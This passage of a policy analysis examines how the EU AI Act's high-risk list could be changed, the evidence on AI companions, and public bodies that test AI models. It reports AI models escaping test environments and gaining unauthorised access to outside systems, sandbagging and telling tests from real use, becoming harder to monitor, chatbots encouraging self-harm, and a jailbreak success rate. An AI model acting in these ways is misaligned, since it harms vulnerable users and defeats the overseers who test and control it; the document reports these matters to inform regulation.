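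The rule's most serious omission is rights. Suppose that CV-filtering software wrongly rejects 200 people a year because of their ethnic origin, that each loses €5,000, and that compliance would cost the industry €3 million. Preventing all of this harm would save only €1 million, so the rule would leave the software off the list. But under EU equality law, employers can't justify discrimination by saying that treating people fairly costs more.

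Article 7 is closer to equality law than to the cost-benefit rule. It makes a risk to fundamental rights a sufficient reason for listing, and its criteria include a system's benefits but not the cost of compliance. That cost can still be considered under proportionality, a general principle of EU law. A sensible regulator would first ask whether a use threatens a right that nothing else protects in practice, and would weigh costs against benefits only for harms that people accept trading against money, such as delays and small financial losses.

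### Adding a use: AI companions

AI companions are chatbots designed for emotional or romantic conversation. They fit none of Annex III's eight areas, so adding them would require a new law. But legislators would want much the same evidence before creating a new area.

| Article 7 criterion | Evidence on AI companions | Favours listing? |
|---|---|---|
| Intended purpose | Emotional support or romance, though most people seek this from general chatbots | Partly |
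| Extent of use | Tens of millions of active users for some apps (Bengio and colleagues) | Yes |
| Data | Intimate conversations; many apps collect extensive personal data (JCOTS) | Yes |
| Autonomy | Nobody normally checks a reply before the user sees it, but the chatbot makes no official decision about anyone | Partly |
| Harm so far | Deaths, lawsuits and reported psychological crises, but little proof of cause | Yes, with doubts |
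| Severity and spread | Includes suicide; risks may be higher for minors and people with mental illness | Yes |
| Dependence on the result | Nobody has to use one, but some users find it hard to stop | Partly |
| Weak position of users | Many are lonely, young or unwell | Yes |
| Reversibility | Harm to health never counts as easily reversible | Yes |
| Benefits | Less loneliness in some studies; practice at conversation | No |
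| Existing EU law | Several laws apply in part | Unclear |

The apparently strong case in the right-hand column depends heavily on the row about past harm. Bengio and colleagues found the research on companions mixed. Some studies link heavy use to more loneliness and dependence, while others find less loneliness or no measurable effect. They also cite OpenAI's estimate that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, then roughly 490,000 people, show signs of an acute mental health crisis. That figure indicates how many vulnerable people talk to a chatbot, whether or not it made them ill.

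Chat logs provide more direct evidence. JCOTS describes a study of more than 390,000 messages from 19 people who said that chatbots had seriously harmed them. When they disclosed suicidal thoughts, the chatbot discouraged self-harm in 56.4% of cases and encouraged or facilitated it in almost 10%. Because the participants volunteered after being harmed, the study can't show how common such replies are, but it does show that chatbots can cause harm in this way.

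AI companions easily meet the severity test, because a suicide is worse than almost any harm that exam-monitoring software, which is already on the list, could cause. Nobody can yet compare the probability of harm from companions with that of the listed uses.

#### What other EU rules already cover

The AI Act's bans on manipulation and exploitation could cover the worst AI companions. Its requirement to tell users they are talking to a machine adds little, because most people who open a companion app know that already. A companion that infers emotions from a voice or face is high-risk under the biometrics area, but one that only reads text probably isn't, because the Act defines emotion recognition by its use of biometric data.

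A chatbot that its maker sells as a treatment for depression is a medical device and needs approval as one. According to *Who profits when AI earns your trust?*, from the Brussels think tank EPC, studying the harms of companion chatbots in a clinical setting would turn them into medical devices under this rule, which blocks the research that regulators need. EPC also expects existing rules to be hard to enforce, because much of the harm happens in private conversations and outside the chatbots' intended use.

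The newest candidate is the Digital Fairness Act, a consumer law that the Commission proposed on 11 November 2026. It would add nearly twenty specific obligations (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, *The Digital Fairness Act*, 2026), but Parliament and the Council have not yet taken positions. It would let users switch off addictive features such as endless scrolling (The Brussels Times, *European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams*, 2026). Sibony, Esposito and colleagues welcomed many of the proposal's ideas but left open how well it would protect people who deal with AI agents (*Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, 2026).

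The European Parliament's resolution on protecting minors takes a blunter approach, calling for a default minimum age of 16 for AI companions, or 13 with parental permission, according to the Digital Fairness Act newsletter's *European Parliament Adopts Protection of Minors Online Report*. The resolution does not bind the Commission.

#### Would listing help?

An entry for AI companions would miss most of the people it was meant to protect. JCOTS cites a British survey in which about a third of respondents had used AI for emotional support in the past year, but only 5% of those had used products sold for companionship. The rest mostly used general chatbots such as ChatGPT, whose intended purpose is much broader.

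In the invented example above, dedicated companions would have 500,000 of the 10 million users. If 20 companies each spent €100,000 on compliance, listing would cost €4 per user and bring a benefit of €1 per user. The benefit would cover the cost only if companions were about four times as harmful per user as chatbots in general. That is plausible, because companions failed the simulated crises about four times as often as general chatbots, but a failed test is only a rough guide to harm.

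JCOTS concluded that separating companions from other chatbots makes little sense for policy, and recommended rules on design features, such as excessive flattery and tricks that keep people talking. That seems right for the EU too. The evidence justifies action on emotional use of chatbots, especially by minors, but a list of intended purposes is a poor tool for it. The Digital Fairness Act, if legislators extend it clearly to chatbots, would cover more of the problem than a new entry in Annex III.

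### Removing a use: exam marking

Suppose that by 2030 exam-marking software makes very few serious errors. That alone wouldn't show that the use no longer poses any significant risk, because the duties may be what keeps the error rate low:

$$\text{observed harm} = \text{underlying harm} \times (1 - r)$$

If inspectors find two serious errors in every 10,000 scripts and the duties prevent a tenth of errors, deleting the entry would raise the rate only to about 2.2. If the duties prevent nine-tenths, the rate would rise to 20.

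One way to tell these cases apart is to plant errors. An exam board could add 100 wrong marks to those that teachers review and count how many the teachers correct. If they catch 90, the accuracy of the final marks depends mostly on human oversight, and the entry should stay. If they catch ten and the final marks are still accurate, the software must be good on its own. Counting ordinary corrections would be easier but misleading, because people tend to accept what a machine suggests. In an experiment with 2,784 participants that Bengio and colleagues describe, people corrected fewer of an AI's mistakes when doing so took extra effort.

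Planted errors test only the human check. Other duties, such as those on data quality, shape the software before anyone buys it, so the Commission needs to compare it with systems that never had to comply. The Act exempts most systems already on sale before 2 December 2027, although the exemption for those meant for public authorities ends in August 2030. For over two years, similar schools may therefore be marking similar scripts with both exempt products and newer ones that must comply. The comparison would be imperfect because the older software will also be worse for reasons unrelated to the duties. It would help if governments recorded baseline error rates in the year left before the duties begin.

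Test environments could fill some of the gaps. *The Bathtub of European AI Governance* (Deckenbrunnen, Buscemi and colleagues, 2026) proposes technical sandboxes, where testers measure properties such as accuracy, robustness and bias, as the main source of evidence for revising the AI Act. For example, a tester could run the same marking program with and without a given safeguard. The paper argues that a single result is too little evidence to change a law, so somebody has to collect the results in a form that allows comparison.

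The samples would need to be large. If a test of *n* scripts finds no serious error, statisticians can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/*n*. Showing a rate under one in 10,000 takes 30,000 scripts with no serious errors. If a tenth of those scripts, or 3,000, come from pupils writing in their second language, the test shows only that the error rate for these pupils is under one in 1,000.

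Capability evidence is of limited use in deciding whether to delete the entry. A benchmark shows what the best models can do, but deletion would lift the rules for every product the entry covers, including cheap ones running on old models. The Commission would need to test the worst software that schools buy.

The Commission would also have to show that deleting the entry leaves protection under EU law unchanged. A national right to appeal against a grade might not count, since it isn't EU law. Deletion looks unlikely for many years. A narrower entry is more realistic, such as one that exempts weekly quizzes but still covers exams that decide who gets into university. The Commission can make that change by delegated act, and if errors rose among the exempted products, it would learn something about those still covered, with little risk to students' futures.

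### How much evidence is enough

AI changes quickly, but evidence about its risks arrives slowly. A government that acts early may entrench rules that don't work, but waiting may leave people exposed to those risks. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma". Their report makes no policy recommendations, and researchers disagree about which mistake is worse.

*A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani et al., 2024) argues that risks should meet a high standard of evidence before governments adopt "highly committal" policies. It calls for research on marginal risk, the harm that AI adds to what people could already do without it. This idea is useful for Annex III. For example, human examiners are sometimes unfair too, so a marking program that is no less fair adds little risk.

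Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell replied in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) that the existing evidence is biased, so a high standard of evidence will systematically neglect some harms. Companies choose what to disclose. For example, Microsoft fixed its Bing chatbot after it threatened users in 2023, but never published a report on the causes. Some harms are also harder to measure. Researchers can easily spot a model that insults a group of people, but not one that associates the group with worse jobs. The tobacco and fossil fuel industries used calls for more research to delay regulation for years.

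Casper and colleagues also object that five of the article's seventeen authors had industry ties that it did not disclose. The complaint is fair, but it doesn't make the article's argument wrong.

More usefully, they distinguish between two kinds of rule. Substantive rules limit what developers may do, and a lack of evidence can be a legitimate reason to postpone them. Process rules, such as duties to register a model or report incidents, limit how developers work. These rules also produce information, so a lack of evidence is a reason to adopt them. Bommasani and colleagues moved some way towards this view when they argued in a 2025 *Science* article that policy should speed up the production of evidence. The remaining dispute is mostly about which rules impose a small enough burden to adopt before the evidence is in.

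By this distinction, a ban needs strong evidence, and an entry in Annex III needs less than a ban but more than a pure process rule. Most of the entry's duties concern process, such as documentation and risk management, but a company can't sell the product until it has met them. Casper and colleagues call the downside of process rules "practically negligible", but their example is a company that has to register a large model. The duties for a hiring tool are much heavier, so their argument only partly applies to Annex III.

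Critics of the Act say it is already too burdensome. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Verfassungsblog, 2026), the legal scholar Raposo complains of overregulation and excessive demands on high-risk systems. The technical standards are unfinished, and a single standard covering health care, policing and education may mean little in any of them. Raposo argues that such complexity favours companies with enough lawyers and money, and so may not protect rights any better. But Raposo does not name any use that should leave Annex III, so the argument supports lowering *c* for every entry rather than removing particular ones.

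Silicon Continent's *Why is the AI Act so hard to kill?* objects to classifying a particular use as high-risk. It describes an American entrepreneur who would not sell a personalised tutoring tool in Europe because it would fall into that category. The entrepreneur wrongly thought the tool would soon be illegal, but companies may sell high-risk systems that meet the requirements. Pupils still lose a product because of this mistake, and the decision rule should include that loss.

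Campaigners, by contrast, oppose loosening the rules. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Omnibus* calls the 2026 amendment a vehicle for deregulation that delayed important safeguards before they had started to apply. In the European Commission's consultation, a fifth of respondents wanted a longer or broader list. The Commission also reported that most respondents did not support removing any use, though some of them may have had no view.

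The critics mostly object to how demanding the duties are, while the campaigners mostly defend how many uses they cover. A shorter set of duties for newly listed uses, perhaps only registration and incident reports, might therefore satisfy some people in both camps. The Commission can't create one by delegated act under Article 7, because every entry in Annex III brings the full set.

The Act makes removing a use harder than adding one, so a mistaken entry could last for years. This strengthens the case for caution. An expiry date would make adding an entry early less risky, but the Act doesn't mention entries that expire, and it is unclear whether letting one lapse would have to meet the test for removal.

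### Triggers

Triggers are a middle course between acting on thin evidence and waiting indefinitely, because the authority commits itself before it knows which companies its decision will affect. For chatbots that people use for emotional support, the Commission could promise to publish a full assessment within 90 days if any two of these things happened:

- a survey found that 10% of teenagers in the EU use chatbots for emotional support every week
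- more than one in ten replies in a secret crisis test were harmful
- national authorities confirmed 20 serious cases in a year.

The numbers are only examples. The Commission could probably adopt triggers like these without a new law, as part of the method the AI Office must develop for the yearly reviews. A trigger that listed a use automatically would be much more vulnerable to a court challenge, because Article 7 requires the Commission to weigh all the criteria. The compute threshold for models is already a modest trigger, since a developer whose model crosses it must notify the Commission.

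Choosing the level is partly a statistical problem. Suppose a use normally produces 25 confirmed cases a year, with random variation. A trigger set at 30 would go off by chance in almost one year out of five. A trigger set at 40 would hardly ever go off by chance, but if the true rate rose by half, it would probably miss the increase that year. Using several kinds of evidence, as in the example, allows lower levels without constant false alarms.

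The main objection to a fixed trigger is that companies would know exactly what to avoid. A company could rename its companion an "assistant", or split one app into three to stay below a user limit. Clarke and colleagues warned in 2021 that firms might play down the role of AI in their decisions. A lender, for example, could use a model to find out which customers default, destroy the model, and have staff apply the results. Companies may also avoid writing problems down. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice that staff should not record dangers in documents that could later turn up in court.

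The systems may distort the results too. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations. A rival or a campaign group could also game the process in the other direction, by organising enough complaints to meet a trigger.

These problems are smaller when a trigger only opens a review, because a company gains little by staying just below the threshold if officials can still open a review themselves. At least one measure should come from a source that companies don't control, such as a household survey. An authority can also game a trigger by setting it so high that nothing ever reaches it, so someone outside the Commission should have a say in where it is set.

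### Lessons from export controls

Clarke and colleagues, citing Nelson (2019), use arms control lists as a cautionary example. These lists are slow to change partly because changes require consensus. In the Wassenaar Arrangement, about 40 countries coordinate controls on weapons and on goods with both civilian and military uses, and any one of them can block a change. The Commission can amend Annex III without consensus among countries, so its delays have other causes.

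The closest precedent for a threshold that follows measurements is the limit the United States placed on computer exports in the 1990s. Computers above a set speed, rated in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), needed an export licence. To reset the limit, the government commissioned a Stanford University study, *Building on the Basics* (1995), by Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart. They looked for the only range in which a limit made sense, from the speed of machines already too common to control up to the lowest speed that important military work required.

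They put the lower number at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS and forecast that it would reach 7,000 by 1997. Many American military applications started at about 7,000 or ran at 10,000 and above. From January 1996, exports to civilian buyers in countries such as China and Russia needed a licence above 7,000 MTOPS, and exports to military buyers needed one above 2,000.

The approach had several strengths. The method was public, it combined measurement with a forecast, and the Stanford team repeated the study in 1998. The limit also rose to 190,000 MTOPS by 2002, 27 times the civilian limit of 1996, doubling about every 15 months.

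In 1998 the US General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, found that the first study had too little empirical support for its claim that machines below the limit were uncontrollable. The government had also not assessed how countries of concern could use faster computers against the United States. It had measured the technology carefully but barely examined the threat, and a regulator that relies on benchmarks risks doing the same.

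Congress required a 180-day wait, later cut to 60 days, before each change to the limit took effect, and computers kept improving in the meantime. Buyers could also get around the limit by linking several machines that were each below it into one that was far above it. In 2000 the auditors called the system ineffective because buyers could do this, and in 2006 the government replaced MTOPS with a new measure.

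The comparison fits the EU's compute threshold for models much better than it fits Annex III. Export officials had a reason to stop controlling a computer once it became common, because control no longer worked, but wider use of a hiring tool gives the Commission more reason to list it, because more people are exposed. Even for models, the EU has no equivalent of the upper number. The Stanford team could ask military laboratories how much computing power their work required, but nobody has established how much training compute a model needs before it becomes dangerous.

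## Public bodies that monitor AI capabilities today

Several governments now employ people to test AI models. The European Commission can change a legal list in response to test results, but it has few testers. Britain's AI Security Institute has more testers and publishes detailed results, but no British law depends on those results.

### The EU AI Office

The Commission set up the AI Office on 24 January 2024, about six months before the AI Act entered into force. According to the OECD, its mandate goes beyond enforcement and includes representing the Commission in international talks. The office can't amend a list itself, because the Commission has to adopt the delegated act that makes the change.

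Only some of the staff at the European Commission's AI Office work on testing. In June 2026 the office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. A month later, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) put the unit at 36. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reports 71 people in the safety and compliance units together, with about 40 more posts expected in 2027, which would bring the total to 111. The campaign group Pour Demain recommended at least 160 staff by 2030 for supervising general-purpose models alone, whereas the 111 would include compliance staff, whose unit also has other work.

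Since 2 August 2026, the EU AI Office has been able to demand documents, evaluate models, and require providers to fix problems or withdraw a model (Christoph, 2026, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*). Under the European Commission's *Article 92* text, the office must consult the AI Board before evaluating a model. It may do so only to check compliance when the provider's documents are not enough, or to investigate systemic risks at EU level.

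These powers are better suited to investigating one model than to running the same tests on every leading model each quarter. To follow trends, the office may have to test mostly models that any customer can buy, as Whittlestone and Clark proposed in 2021.

### How the Commission can test a model

Detailed rules for evaluations took effect on 10 August 2026. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), a decision requesting access must specify the technical means and the deadline. The Commission can ask for:

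- a connection through which its own software can send requests to the model
- the source code and the weights, which are the numbers a model learns in training
- the computers that host the model
- the ability to inspect and change the system's internal state while it runs
- every level of access that the provider's own employees have.

It can also set a minimum speed, so a provider can't comply by offering a connection too slow for thousands of test runs. And it can make the provider switch off any logs that would record the testing, which helps keep test questions secret.

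Access to the weights can help expose a model that someone has trained to fail tests. Testers can train it a little further on similar tasks and see whether the missing skill quickly appears. *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* (Uuk, 2026) cites METR's 2025 test of OpenAI's o3, in which METR warned that its set-up was not robust to deliberate underperformance.

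Uuk, who works for the Future of Life Institute, supported these powers but asked for more. Tests can miss a model's knowledge of pathogens if it has been trained to refuse questions about them, so Uuk wanted the rules to explicitly grant access to versions without safeguards. The final rules don't mention such versions, though the clause on employees' access probably covers any that employees can use. Uuk also wanted the Commission to publish summaries of its findings. The final rules include lengthy protections for business secrets but do not appear to require any publication.

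Experts' independence is another weak point. The European Medicines Agency restricts experts who have worked for drug companies in the past three years, whereas the Commission only has to "take into account" an expert's contracts with AI providers over at least the past 12 months. The final version of the rules added a declaration of interest. Uuk accepted that strict rules would currently exclude too many of the few people able to do the work, and suggested applying them only from August 2028.

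The regulation also allows interim measures. If there is an urgent risk of serious damage and initial evidence that a provider has broken the Act, the Commission can keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings. This could be much faster than changing a list, but it requires a suspected breach, so it would not help against a dangerous new ability in a model whose provider had followed every rule.

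### The first information requests

The AI Office first used its new powers after two incidents in the summer of 2026. An OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The Commission had demanded information from both companies by 9 October, according to dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026).

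*‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the requests covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these documents insufficient and later asked for more. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the companies had to describe every case in which a model breached containment, whether it affected the EU, and what they had changed as a result. Uuk adds that the Commission asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

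If the companies answer fully, the Commission will have a complete count of such escapes at two leading developers. No incident database can provide this, though the public may never see the count.

Whether the Act covers these incidents is disputed. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026), summarizing New York Times reporting, notes that the Act generally exempts testing before a model's release, and lawyers quoted in the press think this exemption covers the escapes. The exemption would be harder to rely on for a model already on sale, and Stan reports that one of the two OpenAI models was the company's flagship, Sol. The Act also applies to some models before release, through the duty to notify the Commission about training compute.

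The breadth of the exemption affects monitoring as well as fines. New capabilities appear first inside companies, sometimes months before release. If the exemption is broad, the AI Office will have little power to demand information when it would be most useful as a warning.

### The November stocktaking

The AI Office presented its stocktaking of AI developments to the Advisory Forum. Two days later, the AI Board's agenda also included a technological stocktaking. The European Commission's *The AI Act Advisory Forum holds its second meeting* lists the topics, including industrial applications, but reports no findings.

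Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the office ran its own tests or summarised other people's, and they can't compare this stocktaking with the next one. If the office published a short version with dated figures, the second review of Annex III could refer to it, and anyone could later check whether the office's expectations were right.

### The Scientific Panel

The European Commission appointed the Scientific Panel's 60 experts in June 2026 for renewable two-year terms. They advise on which models pose systemic risks and how to test them. The members listed on the Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* page include Hobbhahn, who co-wrote the Joint Research Centre's procedure for spotting high-impact capabilities, and Hernández-Orallo, who co-wrote the 2020 Cambridge response calling for independent testing centres.

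A qualified alert from the panel, which may lead to a model's designation, needs a simple majority (31 votes if every member takes part). A third of the members (20 people) can authorise a request for information, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*.

No qualified alert appears to have become public by early December 2026. The Commission also does not appear to have announced designating a model below the compute threshold or removing one from the systemic-risk group. This is less surprising given that the largest models are probably in the group already because of their training compute, and that the Commission was already investigating the summer's incidents. An alert would be most useful for a small model with an unexpected skill, because the compute threshold would miss it.

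The panel has had more influence through ordinary advice. It held a special meeting on loss of control on 9 October and then contributed questions to the requests sent to OpenAI and Anthropic. At its 23 November meeting, it began planning work on evaluations, cyber risk, manipulation, weapons and loss of control. None of these topics is specifically about hiring, credit or exam marking, so the panel's work will mostly be relevant to the rules for models.

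The Commission can appoint panel members as evaluators without an open call. That saves time, but some of the best-qualified people have worked closely with developers. Hobbhahn, for example, heads Apollo Research, which has tested models for OpenAI. The Commission would have to decide in each case how much such a relationship matters.

### The Joint Research Centre, the AI Board and the Advisory Forum

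The Joint Research Centre develops methods and has no powers over companies. Its AI Watch programme collects data on AI progress and aims to give policymakers the forecasts and timelines they need to act in time. The reports it lists include an overview of the robotics industry and a method for rating the maturity of AI technologies. None of these reports includes a test of a current general-purpose model.

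The maturity ratings could still be useful for Annex III. They use Technology Readiness Levels, a nine-step scale from a basic idea to a product proven in normal use. If exam-marking software moved from trials in a few schools to routine use across a country, its rating would rise even with unchanged benchmark scores. That change would be relevant to the Article 7 criterion on how widely people use a system.

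The AI Board can recommend changes to Annex III, but it has no testers and relies on evidence from the Commission and national authorities. At its meeting on 18 November, governments shared their experiences of market surveillance and the bans, the kind of evidence the first review lacked. The Board expects to meet next in early March 2027.

The Advisory Forum lets companies and civil society give formal, non-binding advice. In November it elected two co-chairs, one to represent commercial views and one to represent non-commercial views. The AI Office asked the Forum's members to discuss AI companions or AI agents as possible subjects for advice. Companions are among the uses the Commission is monitoring after its first review, so the Forum could help supply the evidence officials said they needed.

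### The UK AI Security Institute

The British government founded its institute in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and no law gives it powers over companies. Developers voluntarily let it test their models, often before release. In 2025 it reported funding of £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff, over twice as many people as in the AI Office's whole safety unit.

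Its first *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) combined two years of tests on more than 30 models. In early 2024 the models completed about 10% of the cyber tasks that a beginner in the profession could do, and by late 2025 they completed about half. The institute's experts needed ten minutes to find a general way around one model's protections against biological misuse, but more than seven hours for a model released six months later. The report also includes a survey of how many people in Britain use AI for emotional support, which is more relevant to Annex III than most benchmarks.

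The institute's cyber tests show most clearly how quickly measurements can change. It builds simulated company networks, called cyber ranges, and records whether a model can break in and take over. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to beat the institute's small, weakly defended range. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (December 2026) reports that the two OpenAI models took over that range in every completed run, with GPT-6.2 Astra doing so at a median cost of $168. The designers had hardened the network and planted no deliberate way in, and OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had never taken it over.

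The result is limited because the testers had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was actively defending the network, and a set-up error gave the models extra access at the start. It does not show that the models could take over a company whose security staff were watching. The institute still considered the result evidence for the "Critical" cyber rating that OpenAI had given both models.

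The trends report had estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling about every eight months. On that trend, models in December would have completed tasks only twice as long as in April. Going from the easy range to the hardest looks like a bigger step, though the two measures are hard to compare. The EU also took about eight months to pass its 2026 amendment.

No statutory list in Britain depends on the institute's findings. If the institute found that a model could attack power stations, the finding alone would not place the model in a legal category or trigger a duty. The institute could warn ministers and the developer, who would decide what to do.

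Members of Parliament have started to question this arrangement. In September 2026 a committee invited four AI companies and the institute to give evidence. One of its published questions was whether companies should decide for themselves if a model is powerful enough to need independent testing (UK Parliament, *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee*, 2026).

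### The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation

The American counterpart is in the National Institute of Standards and Technology, part of the Department of Commerce. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, and Congress provided up to $10 million for it in 2024. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and changed its mandate. CAISI is now the industry's main contact in government for testing. It focuses on national security risks, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and also assesses foreign AI systems. It is also meant to protect American companies from burdensome regulation abroad, so it would be an awkward partner for a regulator that wanted to extend a list.

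CAISI can't force a company to provide access to its models. OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements with its predecessor in August 2024 that allowed testing before and after release. In 2025 CAISI found a way for an attacker to take control of a user's session in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, and OpenAI fixed it within one business day. A legal process would have been slower, but this voluntary approach worked only because OpenAI wanted to fix the fault.

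CAISI's best-known published evaluation, from September 2025, compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. When CAISI used a common trick for getting round safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. CAISI didn't need DeepSeek's permission, because anyone can download the company's models. To test closed models, it relies on agreements with their developers.

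When CAISI publishes a result, no federal list of AI uses or models changes. The Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, also contains the bureau that runs export controls, so an evaluation could influence which products or companies face restrictions. But the bureau is not required to act on CAISI's findings.

### South Korea's AI Safety Institute

South Korea opened its AI Safety Institute in November 2024 inside a state-funded electronics research institute, with plans for about 30 staff. The AI Basic Act has since given it a legal basis. Its tasks include analysing risks, researching evaluation methods and supporting the safety duties that apply to models above a compute threshold. The institute cannot compel companies to cooperate, but the science ministry can demand documents and inspect premises when it suspects certain breaches.

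The Korean institute is small, but it may have the shortest route from a finding to a legal list, because the science ministry is responsible for both the institute and the AI Basic Act. If the institute showed that therapy chatbots were causing serious harm, the ministry could propose listing them by presidential decree. The EU would need a new law to do the same.

### Testing ability and legal power

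| Body | Access to models | People | Can its findings change a legal list? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | Compulsory, for general-purpose models | More than 140; about 40 in the safety unit | Yes, through Commission decisions and delegated acts |
| Joint Research Centre | No compulsory access | Staff and contracted experts | Only as advice to the Commission |
| Scientific Panel | Can prompt information requests; members can serve as evaluators | 60 part-time experts | An alert can lead to a model's designation |
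| AI Board | None | Representatives of member states | Can recommend changes to Annex III and the bans |
| Advisory Forum | None | Outside organisations | Only as advice |
| UK AI Security Institute | Voluntary, often before release | More than 100 technical staff | No such list exists |
| US CAISI | Voluntary; open models freely | Small | No such list exists |
| South Korea's institute | Voluntary; the ministry has some powers | About 30 planned | Only as advice, but its ministry can propose a decree |

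The British institute has the strongest published record of tests, but it needs developers' consent to test their models. The AI Office can compel access, but it has fewer testers and has published no model evaluations. Developers give the British institute early access partly because a bad result has no automatic legal consequence. If its findings put models on a regulatory list, some companies might delay or limit access, so merging the two roles would not necessarily produce a better body.

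The Commission could instead use results that others publish. Under Annex XIII, it must consider benchmarks and evaluations when it designates a model, but it does not have to run them itself. For example, it could cite a British cyber test to support designating a small model. The provider would probably object that it had no chance to check the method, so the AI Office should at least be able to repeat the most important part of the test.

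Another EU law, the Digital Services Act, already links a measurement to a list more directly. It puts extra duties on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and the Commission has designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine under it, according to Uuk. This designation, the EU's clearest response so far to ChatGPT's growth, is based on user numbers. These are easier to count than capabilities, and the threshold is the same for every company.

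The gap is wider for the uses in Annex III, because none of these bodies routinely tests the products the list covers. The British survey on emotional support comes close to what Article 7 requires, but the institute carried it out for other reasons. To find out whether recruitment software rejects good applicants, an official would have to commission a study or wait for national authorities to investigate.

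### Checking what companies declare

Regulators get most of their information about advanced models from the companies that make them. In an open letter to EU leaders that Uuk summarises, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain argued that the most demanding duties for these models depend on providers' own declarations. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify providers' claims, such as those about computing power and evaluation results. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that leaders of 21 countries and the Commission had already called for mandatory testing of the most advanced AI in September.

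Computing power is probably the easiest claim to check, because officials can estimate it in a second way:

$$C = n \times r \times u \times t$$

Here *n* is the number of chips, *r* the top speed of each, *u* the share of that speed the developer achieves in practice and *t* the training time. A training run on 10,000 chips, each with a top speed of 10^15 operations a second and running at 40% of that speed, would reach 10^25 operations in 29 days. If a developer declared half that many operations but had rented those chips for two months, the AI Office could ask what the rest of the time was for. The developer may have an innocent explanation, such as failed experiments.

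Evaluation results are harder to verify because someone has to run the tests again. But the office doesn't need to repeat all of them. A company gains nothing on average from a false declaration if

$$q \times d \times F > G$$

where *q* is the chance of a check, *d* the chance that the check exposes the falsehood, *F* the fine and *G* the gain from lying. Suppose a company with a turnover of €20 billion could save €30 million by hiding a dangerous capability, and that a check would expose it half the time. The maximum fine is 3% of turnover, or €600 million, so the Commission would need to check slightly more than one declaration in ten. If it usually imposed only a tenth of the maximum, checking every declaration would barely be enough.

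A small team could do a lot if companies believed the fines would be large. They have little reason to believe that now, because the Commission has announced no fines under these rules. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament from the same party as the Commission's president, has already said that enforcement of the Act falls short of what he would like.

Security is a reasonable objection to more public verification. A regulator that holds a model's weights becomes a target for spies and criminals, and a leak would do far more damage than a false report. The rules require evaluators to have security protocols, but a public body with 40 testers may struggle to match the defences of a large AI company. Testing on the developer's computers reduces this risk but gives the developer more chance to interfere.

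A test that finds no problems can also reassure people too much. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported that leading models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, and can better control what their reasoning shows when asked to. A public test of such a model might confirm the company's figures and miss the same problem the company missed. This is a reason to give public testers deeper access than they would need to repeat the company's tests, and to let them design tests the company hasn't seen.

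## International monitoring and its use by national regulators

Few countries have as many public testers as Britain, so governments have started to share the work of monitoring AI. No international body can add a use to Annex III or designate a model under EU law, but several produce evidence that a national regulator could use:

| Effort | How often it reports | Runs its own tests? | What a regulator could take from it directly |
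|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report | Yearly, with shorter updates | No | Summaries of research on a risk, with references |
| UN scientific panel | Yearly, with briefs on single topics | No | The same, but covering benefits as well as risks |
| International network of AI institutes | After joint tests and meetings | Yes, through its members | Test methods and some of the tasks |
| OECD's AI observatory | Continuously | No | Incident records and other countries' AI policies |
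| Stanford's AI Index | Yearly | No | Trends in benchmark scores, investment and adoption |

### Reviews of the science

The International AI Safety Report summarises research on what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it poses and how developers can reduce them. Countries at the 2023 AI summit in Bletchley, England, asked for the series. The British government commissioned the 2026 edition, and the UK AI Security Institute houses the secretariat, according to IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chairs the report. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Ravindran and colleagues, 2026), 29 countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated an adviser, but the report's independent experts had full discretion over its content. A full report appears only once a year, so the team also publishes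 updates. AAP's *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released* describes one on technical safeguards, which came out a little over two months before the 2026 edition.

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is newer and has a more formal mandate. The General Assembly created it by consensus in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members to three-year terms in February 2026. The Secretary-General had chosen them from more than 2,600 applicants, with no more than two from any country. The consensus had weakened by the time of the appointments, and the United States asked for a recorded vote on them, according to New Kerala's *UN Launches Global AI Panel with 40 Experts*. UN staff support the panel, but its findings do not need the UN's approval, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*. The panel may not examine military AI.

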